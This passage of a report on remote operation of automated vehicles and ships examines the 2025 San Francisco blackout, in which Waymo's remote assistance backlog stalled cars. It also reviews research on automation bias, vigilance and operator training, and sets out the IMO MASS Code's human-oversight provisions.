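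Estimates based on ordinary days can make staffing look much easier. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* repeats a calculation by Goodall that 19,072 operators working shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. On average, only about 2,400 of them would be busy at once. But the 397-hour figure is based on how often Waymo's automation disengaged in California in 2018, and disengagements are not the same as requests for help. The average is also a poor guide to a day when thousands of cars meet the same problem.

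### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent an operator a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the reply. The requests came faster than operators could answer them, and cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

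The timeline draws on three accounts. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's transport agency replied on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The mayor's text messages appear in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026).

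| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic, and have to move it to make room for other units |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests begin to rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance; a stopped Waymo car blocks it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
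| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo's hotline about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car blocking a fire engine on the same street |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |
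| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana texts the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo points out that its figure includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. The company at first withheld the number as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

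San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes the true number of incidents was higher, because staff put their other duties before record-keeping.

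Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was in effect a second queue, overloaded by the same event. A dispatcher could be on hold about a blocked road while the car blocking it was waiting for remote assistance. Waymo has not published whether anyone matched the hotline calls to the cars' requests.

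### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. At a city hearing in March 2026, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, the company's Chinmay Jain said that the cars handled the early stages of the blackout but sent more requests as it continued into the evening. The electricity company's forecasts for restoring power had also proved too optimistic. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said the company did not pause the service immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. He called Waymo's delay in communicating with the city unacceptable.

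Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. The timeline partly supports him. Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the requests surged, and reports to the city peaked after the suspension, which suggests that suspending service does not quickly clear cars already in a jam. The case for stopping the whole service over the single blocked fire unit at 2:20 p.m. is less clear.

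The slow hotline was a known problem. According to the SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times on 8 June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the data link might have failed or the cars might have rejected every suggestion from their operators. Waymo's later account points to the backlog instead. But it does not rule out another possibility Smith raised, that the company had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of operators alone.

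### What a team has to know

Each operator that evening could have answered every request correctly without knowing that the city was filling with stopped cars. A remote assistant sees one car at a time, and a prompt about a dark traffic signal looks the same whether ten cars are waiting or several hundred. Operators therefore have to understand the system as a team as well as individually, and someone has to have the job of watching the whole fleet.

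That supervisor needs to see the number of requests by type and place, the longest wait, how many operators are free, and which cars are stopped in traffic. The rate of increase matters because it gives a warning. Suppose demand in the invented example climbs steadily from 3,000 to 12,000 requests an hour over one hour. It passes 6,000 after 20 minutes and the team's limit of 8,400 after 36, so an alert set at 6,000 would leave 16 minutes to act. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about signals that are not working.

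The team also needs to know which requests can wait, so that it helps a car in front of an ambulance before one that could sit at the kerb for an hour. The cars' requests may not contain this information, so the control room has to combine them with calls from the city. The right order also depends on where the cars are, because telling the third car in a line to proceed achieves nothing until the first has moved. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and argued that clearing the jam might require releasing particular cars first.

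Finally, the supervisor must have the authority to change what the fleet does, by keeping cars out of an area, changing when they request confirmation, or stopping new trips. Otherwise, the supervisor cannot keep the queue of requests from growing. At 4 p.m. on the day of the blackout, Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still operating and monitoring the situation. The mayor got Waymo to act by texting its co-chief executive, but a city cannot rely on that in an earthquake. Whoever has this authority needs a threshold for suspending service, agreed in advance, because a suspension costs money and strands passengers, which makes it tempting to wait for the power to come back.

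### Ways to prevent or clear a backlog

Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, adds little delay for the other cars. In the example with 830 cars waiting, an operator becomes free about every half-second, so moving a car that is blocking an ambulance to the front of the queue cuts its wait from six minutes to less than a second. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems. Triage does not reduce the total workload, and it fails if nobody knows which car is in the way.

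Cutting the number of confirmations reduces the operators' load. Suppose that 9,000 of the 12,000 requests an hour concern dark signals, and a software change removes two-thirds of them, leaving 6,000 requests an hour in total. Those would occupy 50 operators, well within the team's capacity. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Jain said at the hearing that cars in such a region need not contact remote assistance at dark signals.

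The drawback is that this removes a check. How much that matters depends on how often operators used to tell a car to stay where it was, which Waymo has not published. If they almost always answered "proceed", the confirmations added delay and very little safety. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued similarly in the Mass Transit article that the cars could have avoided the jams without this extra layer. But a mistaken regional mark would affect every car in the area at once. A car that cannot see a working signal because of glare might treat it as dead and enter the junction against a red light. The mark should therefore count only as supporting evidence, and a car should still ask an operator when cross traffic is flowing as though it had a green light.

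Extra staff would help if they could start quickly. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures and for federal rules to govern these operations. In the example, the team needs 30 more people to keep up with new requests, and more than that to clear the backlog quickly. The extra staff would have to be trained for the type of question and available within minutes. Operators based elsewhere have an advantage because a local disaster will not cut their power or keep them from work. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity.

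*Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes cars stuck in traffic on 4 July 2026, some with dead batteries. Adding remote assistants cannot move a car that has no power, so a plan for the control room also has to include enough recovery crews.

A fleet-wide fallback, in which all the cars in an area pull over or leave, removes the source of the requests. It has to begin before the roads jam, and it must work without operators, who may be out of reach. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic on 31 March 2026. Police said nobody was hurt. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the cars stopped on the spot as a fallback because they had lost their connection to Baidu's servers. It also describes several rear-end collisions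 and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

Stopping on the spot may be tolerable for one car but dangerous for a hundred, so designers should assess a fallback state for the whole fleet as well as for a single vehicle. Smith would also set a minimum standard for what counts as a fallback state. He says that if a system's cars pause in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, the system arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

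The SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies test with public agencies and update as their fleets grow, because the risk to a city increases with the number of cars. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues to address in that proceeding. The company has made sensible changes, but the city is reasonable to want them tested before the next emergency, especially since it cannot see where each car stopped or for how long.

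Feng and three co-authors propose what they call proactive remote operation. Operators would receive more information about the system and monitor vehicles more closely, so that they could anticipate problems instead of waiting for a prompt. The researchers expect faster responses and fewer bad decisions, since an operator who has been following a car does not have to rebuild situation awareness from scratch. They also hope the approach will help operators stay alert.

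Closely monitoring a whole fleet would be expensive. If one person can watch only two cars well, 3,000 cars would need 1,500 operators on duty, about 21 times as many as Waymo had. A company could instead closely monitor only the cars approaching a known problem, such as the edge of a blackout, and have a supervisor anticipate demand from the rest.

The company would also have to decide which cars to assign to each operator. Feng warns against assigning two nearby vehicles to the same operator, because one erratic driver could endanger both. But during a blackout it might work better for one operator to handle every car at a junction, since that operator would already know the scene and could see which car to release first. The researchers have not yet tested their approach and plan to begin with simulations or controlled environments in which operators oversee several vehicles.

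## How well people oversee automation, and whether knowledge helps

Having operators watch vehicles more closely helps only if they notice when automation goes wrong and then act well. Psychologists have tested whether people do both for decades, mostly in simulated control rooms and cockpits, and medical researchers have recently added experiments with learned AI. People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right. Some kinds of training can help them do parts of the job better.

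### The ironies of automation

The classic statement of the problem comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial process control. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can.
2. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and with watching the automation in case it fails.
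3. People keep their skills by using them, and the automation now does most of the work that gave them practice.
4. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual from someone who now has less.

Bainbridge described three things an operator loses. The first is manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the process like a beginner again. The second is knowledge of the process, which fades because people recall best what they use often. The third is a current picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. A remote operator who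 connects to a stopped car has only seconds to do the same.

The problem gets worse as automation becomes more reliable. If a failure occurs once in every 10,000 hours of an operator's work, someone who works 1,800 hours a year will encounter it about every five and a half years. If engineers make the failure ten times rarer, most operators will never encounter it in their careers. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

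The argument applies most strongly to a remote operator who takes the controls only as a last resort, as at Tesla, or who must notice an error that the car has not flagged. It applies less to Vay's remote drivers, who drive every day, and to Waymo's assistants, who answer requests throughout a shift, because both get plenty of practice at their routine work.

### Whether skills fade

Recent evidence on skill loss comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious ones on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, describes a study that compared examinations done without AI before and after AI came into routine use. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. Other things may have changed over the same period, and Sánchez treats the result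 as a reason for further research.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, their results were no better or worse than at the start, adjusted for differences between patients. For all 13 doctors together, the margin of error includes a small decline but not one as steep as in the earlier study.

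Skill loss is therefore not inevitable, at least over months. But these doctors kept handling the instrument and looking at every picture while the AI was running. An operator whose automation does the whole job gets no such practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, and adds that newcomers may never acquire the skills that today's supervisors may lose. Bainbridge raised the same concern in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring the first automated plants with skills their successors would not have.

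### Watching for rare events

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention to something that seldom changes. Bainbridge, citing experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch an almost unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), later research confirms that monitoring gets worse the longer people do it, though the decline is gradual rather than a cut-off at 30 minutes.

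Bainbridge proposed having an automatic alarm do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked for a long time. Plants sometimes made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, a Coventry experiment, shows how heavily people monitoring automated vehicles can rely on the vehicles' own messages. Each of 24 participants watched fleets of three to nine simulated vehicles and decided which ones needed help. When a vehicle requested help, participants intervened 92% of the time. When it did not, they left it alone 94% of the time. Following the messages was reasonable because they were informative, but people who follow them this closely add little protection when a vehicle fails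 to detect its own problem. Each trial lasted only 15 minutes, too short to show how the same people would perform hours into a shift.

Remote assistants do not have to monitor cars continuously, so nobody may be watching when a car makes a mistake with high confidence, as with the rolling roadblock.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output, or the lack of one, without enough checking. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows incorrect automated advice.

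In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule to study commission errors, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students had to diagnose and repair faults. Some worked by hand, and the others had an aid that proposed a diagnosis, which they could check by opening readings on the screen. The aid was right for several blocks of trials and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen participants followed it, including up to half of those in some groups. Of the students working by hand, 93% diagnosed that fault correctly.

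Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to detect the aid's mistake. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the participants who caught the mistake slowed down when the numbers did not fit. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It is a serious problem for anyone auditing operators, because a log would show that these people had completed the whole check.

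Advice about what to do can mislead people more than information about what is happening. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved decisions when they were correct, but pilots with a wrong aid did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended actions. The pilots followed it even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that it was wrong, a cue a remote pilot would not have.

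The same tendency appears with modern AI. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions made the people reading the images much less accurate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if a correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Control-room operators would face the same kind of pressure if they could accept a suggestion with one click but had to fill in a form to reject it.

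The strength of automation bias among professionals is less certain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found weaker effects or none. Experts have more reason to check, and more knowledge to check with. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found over-reliance and insufficient monitoring among both experts and beginners, especially when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do in a control room with a queue of waiting cars.

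People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. An operator who rejects a sound plan may needlessly leave a car in the road, so reducing trust is not a good aim in itself.

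### Taking back control

People who have not been controlling a machine are often slow or clumsy when they have to take over again, a problem researchers call being "out of the loop". A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two amounts of automation. It ranked the versions in each experiment by amount of automation and measured how closely performance followed the ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. With more automation, routine performance rose (0.51), but performance after the automation failed tended to fall (−0.34), as did situation awareness (−0.29). The harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

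The ranks show the direction of an effect but not its size, since a small loss and a disastrous one can have the same rank. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness, and they have looked separately at the experiments that resemble complex workplaces. The general pattern is plausible, but a designer cannot use it to predict how much slower a particular operator will be.

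The life-support experiment shows that some skills suffer more than others. After working with an aid, the students had to manage faults by hand again. Students who had carried out repairs themselves got better at controlling the oxygen level, but those whose aid had carried out the repairs did not. All the groups kept their ability to diagnose faults. A remote assistant who has spent a year approving routes may therefore still understand traffic well but be out of practice at steering.

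More automation does not always make operators worse at recovering from failures. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lorenz and others in which the most automated aid acted by itself unless the operator stopped it within a fixed time. The people who used it recovered better when it failed, apparently because they used that time to check its diagnosis. The result is hard to interpret because the groups differed in time pressure and practice, but it suggests that a short compulsory pause before an action could keep an operator more involved, if the action can be delayed.

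### Does it help to teach people how the system fails?

Two experiments with the life-support simulation tested this fairly directly. In the 2008 study *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told all participants that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the participants and worked perfectly for the rest. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

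The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues involved 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then diagnosed 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Experience of failure | Trust | Checking | Mistakes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed faults in training (Bahner and colleagues) | Not measured | More readings opened while no alarm was showing, but no more checking of diagnoses | 18% overlooked the first missed fault, against 80% without the experience; about three-quarters of both groups accepted the wrong diagnosis |
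| One wrong diagnosis at the start (Manzey and colleagues) | Fell sharply, then partly recovered | 97% of the necessary readings opened, against 92% without the experience | 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, against 20% without the experience |

In the 2008 experiment, warning people that the aid could miss faults did not work well on its own. Everyone had been warned, but most of those who had not seen the aid miss a fault overlooked the first one it missed. By the second, they did about as well as the group that had seen it happen, so they had learned from one failure during the work what they had not learned from the warning. The groups had only about a dozen people each, but the difference between them at the first missed fault was very large.

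The benefit was also narrow. People who had seen the aid miss a fault watched more carefully for other missed faults, but they accepted a wrong diagnosis as readily as anyone else. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more carefully when the system appeared normal. A remote assistant who has practised catching bad routes may therefore be no better at catching a misread traffic light. Trainers would need to include each important kind of failure, which they can take from the hazard analysis.

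In the 2012 experiment, the students' trust in the automation recovered over the following faults, though not completely, while their checking stayed nearly perfect. A company's survey of how much its operators trust the automation therefore doesn't measure whether they check it.

The early failure reduced the chance of following a wrong diagnosis from about 0.2 to 0.045, which would take the human safety layer from failing the usual standard of 0.1 to meeting it. But only two of the 44 people in the better group made the mistake, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.15. The sessions also lasted only hours, so the experiment does not show whether the habit of checking would survive six months of correct advice.

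The 2012 experiment also did not test whether these participants could have corrected the problem. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, to ask what they had seen. Rejecting bad advice is necessary for a recovery, but the operator must still find out what is wrong and control the machine. The 737 pilots who could explain the automatic throttle afterwards, but had not disconnected it, show that people can understand a system and still fail to act on that knowledge.

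*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later experiment is consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", because although one failure had made the mistake much rarer, two people still followed the wrong diagnosis.

### Simulators, AI courses and explanations

Bainbridge argued that operators would neither understand nor remember much theory taught without practical exercises. The kind of simulator they need depends on the skill. Research Bainbridge cites found that still pictures were adequate for faults visible in a steady display, but faults that appear as changes over time needed a moving simulation. By the same reasoning, an operator could learn from photographs which vehicles are school buses, but would need video to practise judging whether their lights are flashing. A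 remote driver needs a simulator that responds to the controls with a realistic delay.

No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies and using faults known to the trainer but not to the trainee, so that operators practise reasoning about something unfamiliar. Operators also have to fill in whatever written procedures leave out, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train them to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

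General courses about AI have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI if they are trained to use it. Sánchez, however, describes a trial in which doctors with such training were still misled by the model's errors. Both findings can be right, because a course may help people use good advice without helping them recognise a bad answer in a particular case.

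*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% among the general public, but were no more likely to accept correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so the study does not show that training caused the difference. It also did not test whether people noticed problems that the AI had missed.

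Suppose operators receive 10,000 pieces of advice, of which 100 are wrong. If training has the effect seen in the 2012 experiment, they will follow about 16 fewer of the wrong ones. If it also makes them reject an extra 1% of the correct ones, it will cause 99 needless delays. Those delays are worth accepting if a wrong command could kill someone, but not if it would only make a route slightly longer. Trainers should therefore measure how often operators reject correct advice as well as how often they follow wrong advice.

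Many designers hope an AI system can provide the necessary knowledge by explaining its answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews work suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a car that outlines the stop arm it has detected lets the operator compare the outline with the picture. If it displays only "signals inactive, 93% confidence", the operator has another claim but no easier way to test it.

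Explanations can also make people think they understand more than they do. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on language models in which people who received fluent help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. In 1983, Bainbridge speculated that operators might learn little about a process if the display was so clear that they never had to think about it.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research in *Trusting the Tool*. In the case of the school bus in Austin, the operator would describe the lights before learning what the car had concluded. This takes little time and needs no extra knowledge. It also gives the company a record of how often the operator and the car disagree. It does not help if the picture is too poor for either to judge the lights correctly.

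### The case against relying on oversight

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee those algorithms. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can make matters worse because they make flawed systems look legitimate and give the public a false sense of security. Scholars have since applied the argument to the European Union's oversight rules for AI.

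The second part of the argument does not follow from the first, because an ineffective overseer might only waste money. The harm arises if an agency would not have used the algorithm without one. In remote operation, that would mean a company putting a car on the road that it would otherwise have kept in testing, on the grounds that a person can always help. Koopman comes close to making this accusation when he writes that talk of remote assistance lets the industry avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too early. In their letters to Markey, the companies say instead that the car is safe without the operator. Green's objection is weaker against a company that keeps to that position when it argues for permission to operate, but it applies fully to one that counts the operator as a safeguard and has never measured how often the operator succeeds.

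In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues at Coventry University (2026) reviewed research on remote operation and matched people's limitations to the tasks that companies propose to give them. They criticise the assumption that a remote operator can easily replace a safety officer inside the vehicle, and note that some business plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. They think delay, unreliable links and divided attention make the remote job fundamentally different. They argue that the industry should ask under what conditions remote operation is appropriate, rather than whether it is possible, and that some roles should be limited or avoided.

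The experiments above support such distinctions. The hardest role to justify is watching many moving vehicles and having to step in within seconds, because it combines weak vigilance, a poor view and slow recovery. A person who answers a question from a safely stopped car has time to look and only one scene to understand. Waymo also has more than 30 vehicles per operator, but its operators answer requests instead of supervising continuously, so the ratio alone is not enough to judge the role.

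### The case for keeping people involved

Defenders of human oversight reply that people handle situations no designer foresaw. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's idea to the profession that studies human error. Engineers use procedures, training and automation to control variation in what people do, but few of those measures would work unless people adapted them to circumstances. The Coast Guard crew who restarted their drone's engine in 2004 are an example. Accident records make operators look worse than they are, because investigators write long reports on the crashes people fail to prevent, while most rescues are barely documented.

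This is a good reason not to judge people by accidents alone, but it does not give a success rate. A company could estimate one by recording how often operators corrected the automation and how often they made things worse. Bainbridge thought people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which is a reason to give them unusual cases that develop slowly.

Another reply is that designers can improve and test oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that the interface can support the overseer, and that researchers have neglected the design of the job. A sensible job might include enough variety to keep people alert and short periods of real control, which Bainbridge recommended in every shift where feasible.

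A Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it, the standard method. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, with 44% less reading work. The trial measured how well the radiologists and the AI did together, but not how often radiologists would catch the AI's mistakes. A regulator who wanted to count radiologists as a safeguard against those mistakes would need a separate test.

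That test could show remote operators recorded scenes with known errors, mixed in with ordinary ones. Bainbridge warned against making the live automation fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Recorded scenes avoid most of that problem if the company keeps them separate from real vehicles and tells the operator the right answer soon afterwards.

### Where knowledge cannot help

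An operator who understands the system perfectly still needs a cue to act, enough time and a working control. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, because a person cannot work out what is happening in time. Reflexes can help with slightly slower failures if the operator practises them often on a realistic simulator.

Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the operator gets no cue until it is too late. For example, an autopilot may hold a ship on course by applying more and more rudder as the steering gear weakens, and the crew ashore see a steady course until the rudder reaches its limit. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor such unusual movements themselves and fail obviously. A more basic problem arises when automation makes decisions faster, and from more data, than any person can.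 The operator can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable and cannot check each decision as it happens.

In other cases the operator knows what is wrong but can do nothing about it. Once the crew at Nogales had cut the radio link, they could not have restarted the engine even if they had correctly diagnosed why it stopped. Similarly, a remote assistant whose company has not provided a stop command cannot stop a car that they see start to move towards someone.

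These limits restrict what training can achieve. Suppose that of every 100 dangerous errors by the automation, 30 leave the operator too little time, 20 produce no visible cue and 10 occur when the operator has no effective control, with no overlap between these groups. The operator has a chance of stopping the other 40. If training raises the success rate in those cases from 50% to 90%, the operator will stop 36 errors instead of 20, a worthwhile gain. The 60 errors the operator cannot stop require faster automatic protection, better sensors or another way to stop the machine. Bainbridge advised against building a process at all if a fast failure would have unacceptable consequences and no automatic response is reliable enough.

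## Rules and training for remote operators

Training cannot make up for missing time, information or controls, so good rules have to cover what a company gives its operators as well as what the operators know. The most detailed rules are for ships, but the international code that contains them is not yet binding. Several countries have binding road laws, but these mostly set requirements for the vehicle or the company and contain much less about what the operator must understand.

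### The international code for ships

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, and the shore centres that operate them. The Code is not mandatory. Nearly all its duties are worded as "should", and each country decides how far to apply them to the ships it registers. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

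The Code starts from the operational envelope, which describes what the whole ship can and cannot do. The envelope includes where the ship may sail, the traffic and network coverage it can cope with, and which tasks belong to people and which to software. Each automated or remotely operated system also has its own operational design domain, and should be able to detect when it has left that domain. The table shows how the Code treats increasingly serious problems, with illustrative examples.

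| Condition | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One system leaves its design domain, but the ship stays inside its envelope | Fog blinds a camera, and the radar still tracks the traffic | The ship continues in a degraded state |
| The ship leaves its envelope | The radar fails as well | The ship enters a predefined fallback state, such as holding its position |
| The fallback state is not available or not enough | The engine fails, and the ship drifts | The operator receives an alert and starts a contingency plan |

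An operator who knows only which systems have failed cannot tell which row applies. The fog is a minor problem if the radar works but a serious one if it doesn't, so the operator has to know what the remaining systems can do together. Designers also have to consider the systems together. The Code calls for a risk assessment that covers events affecting several systems at once, and for independent safety layers in proportion to the risk. Depending on that assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

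### What the code asks of operators and their employers

Under the Code's chapter on human oversight, operators should be able to interpret the system's output, check its decisions and override it. They should also "always be able and prepared to take over" its functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Taken literally, that standard is impossible to meet, because people who have only been watching a machine are often slow or clumsy when they take control.

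The Code is more realistic about what operators need to take over. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation first. The Code doesn't specify how many minutes that is, but a regulator could time operators in a simulator and require the ship to raise the alarm early enough for the slowest of them. The navigation system's override should work immediately and independently of that system. Operators should also help test the whole system in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificate, which gives them a chance to find confusing displays while the designers can still change them.

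The chapter on alerts addresses several of the failures at Nogales, where every fault had the same tone and the warnings had no order of urgency. Where practicable, one situation should produce one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose an action. The alert should lead the operator to the workstation that deals with the problem. The Code's list of events that deserve an alert includes:

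- the ship enters a fallback state, or needs to and cannot;
- a critical system is about to leave its design domain;
- a failure removes a backup;
- the control centre itself loses power, software or communications.

The third item is the most useful for an operator who needs to know how many safety layers are left, because losing a backup may have no visible effect on the ship. The Code also classes an abnormal condition that affects more than one ship as an alarm, second in urgency only to an emergency alarm. The same rule in a control room for driverless cars would have given operators an early warning of the San Francisco blackout.

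The chapter on remote operations says that operators should know, while they work, the state of the connection, which systems they can control, where control lies, and when the ship or the control centre has left the envelope. When one station hands a ship to another, two stations must not be able to control it at once. Both the ship and the centre should show who has control, and the transfer should not interrupt that control. The Predator B's consoles would not have met that last requirement, although a designer would still have had to discover that a lever in the wrong position could interrupt control.

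The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. It lists adding a second ship to a control centre approved for one as an example of a change that may require a new review. Governments have not settled whether one master may be responsible for several ships at once. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft that Germany prepared with other countries and seafarers' organisations, would leave that question to the trial period before the mandatory version of the Code.

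The Code expects remote operators to hold qualifications at least equal to those under STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and certification. They also need training in remote operation, which should enable them to understand the ship's and the centre's systems "and their associated components", and the result should be evaluated. They should then learn the arrangements of each ship the company assigns them to and take part in its emergency drills.

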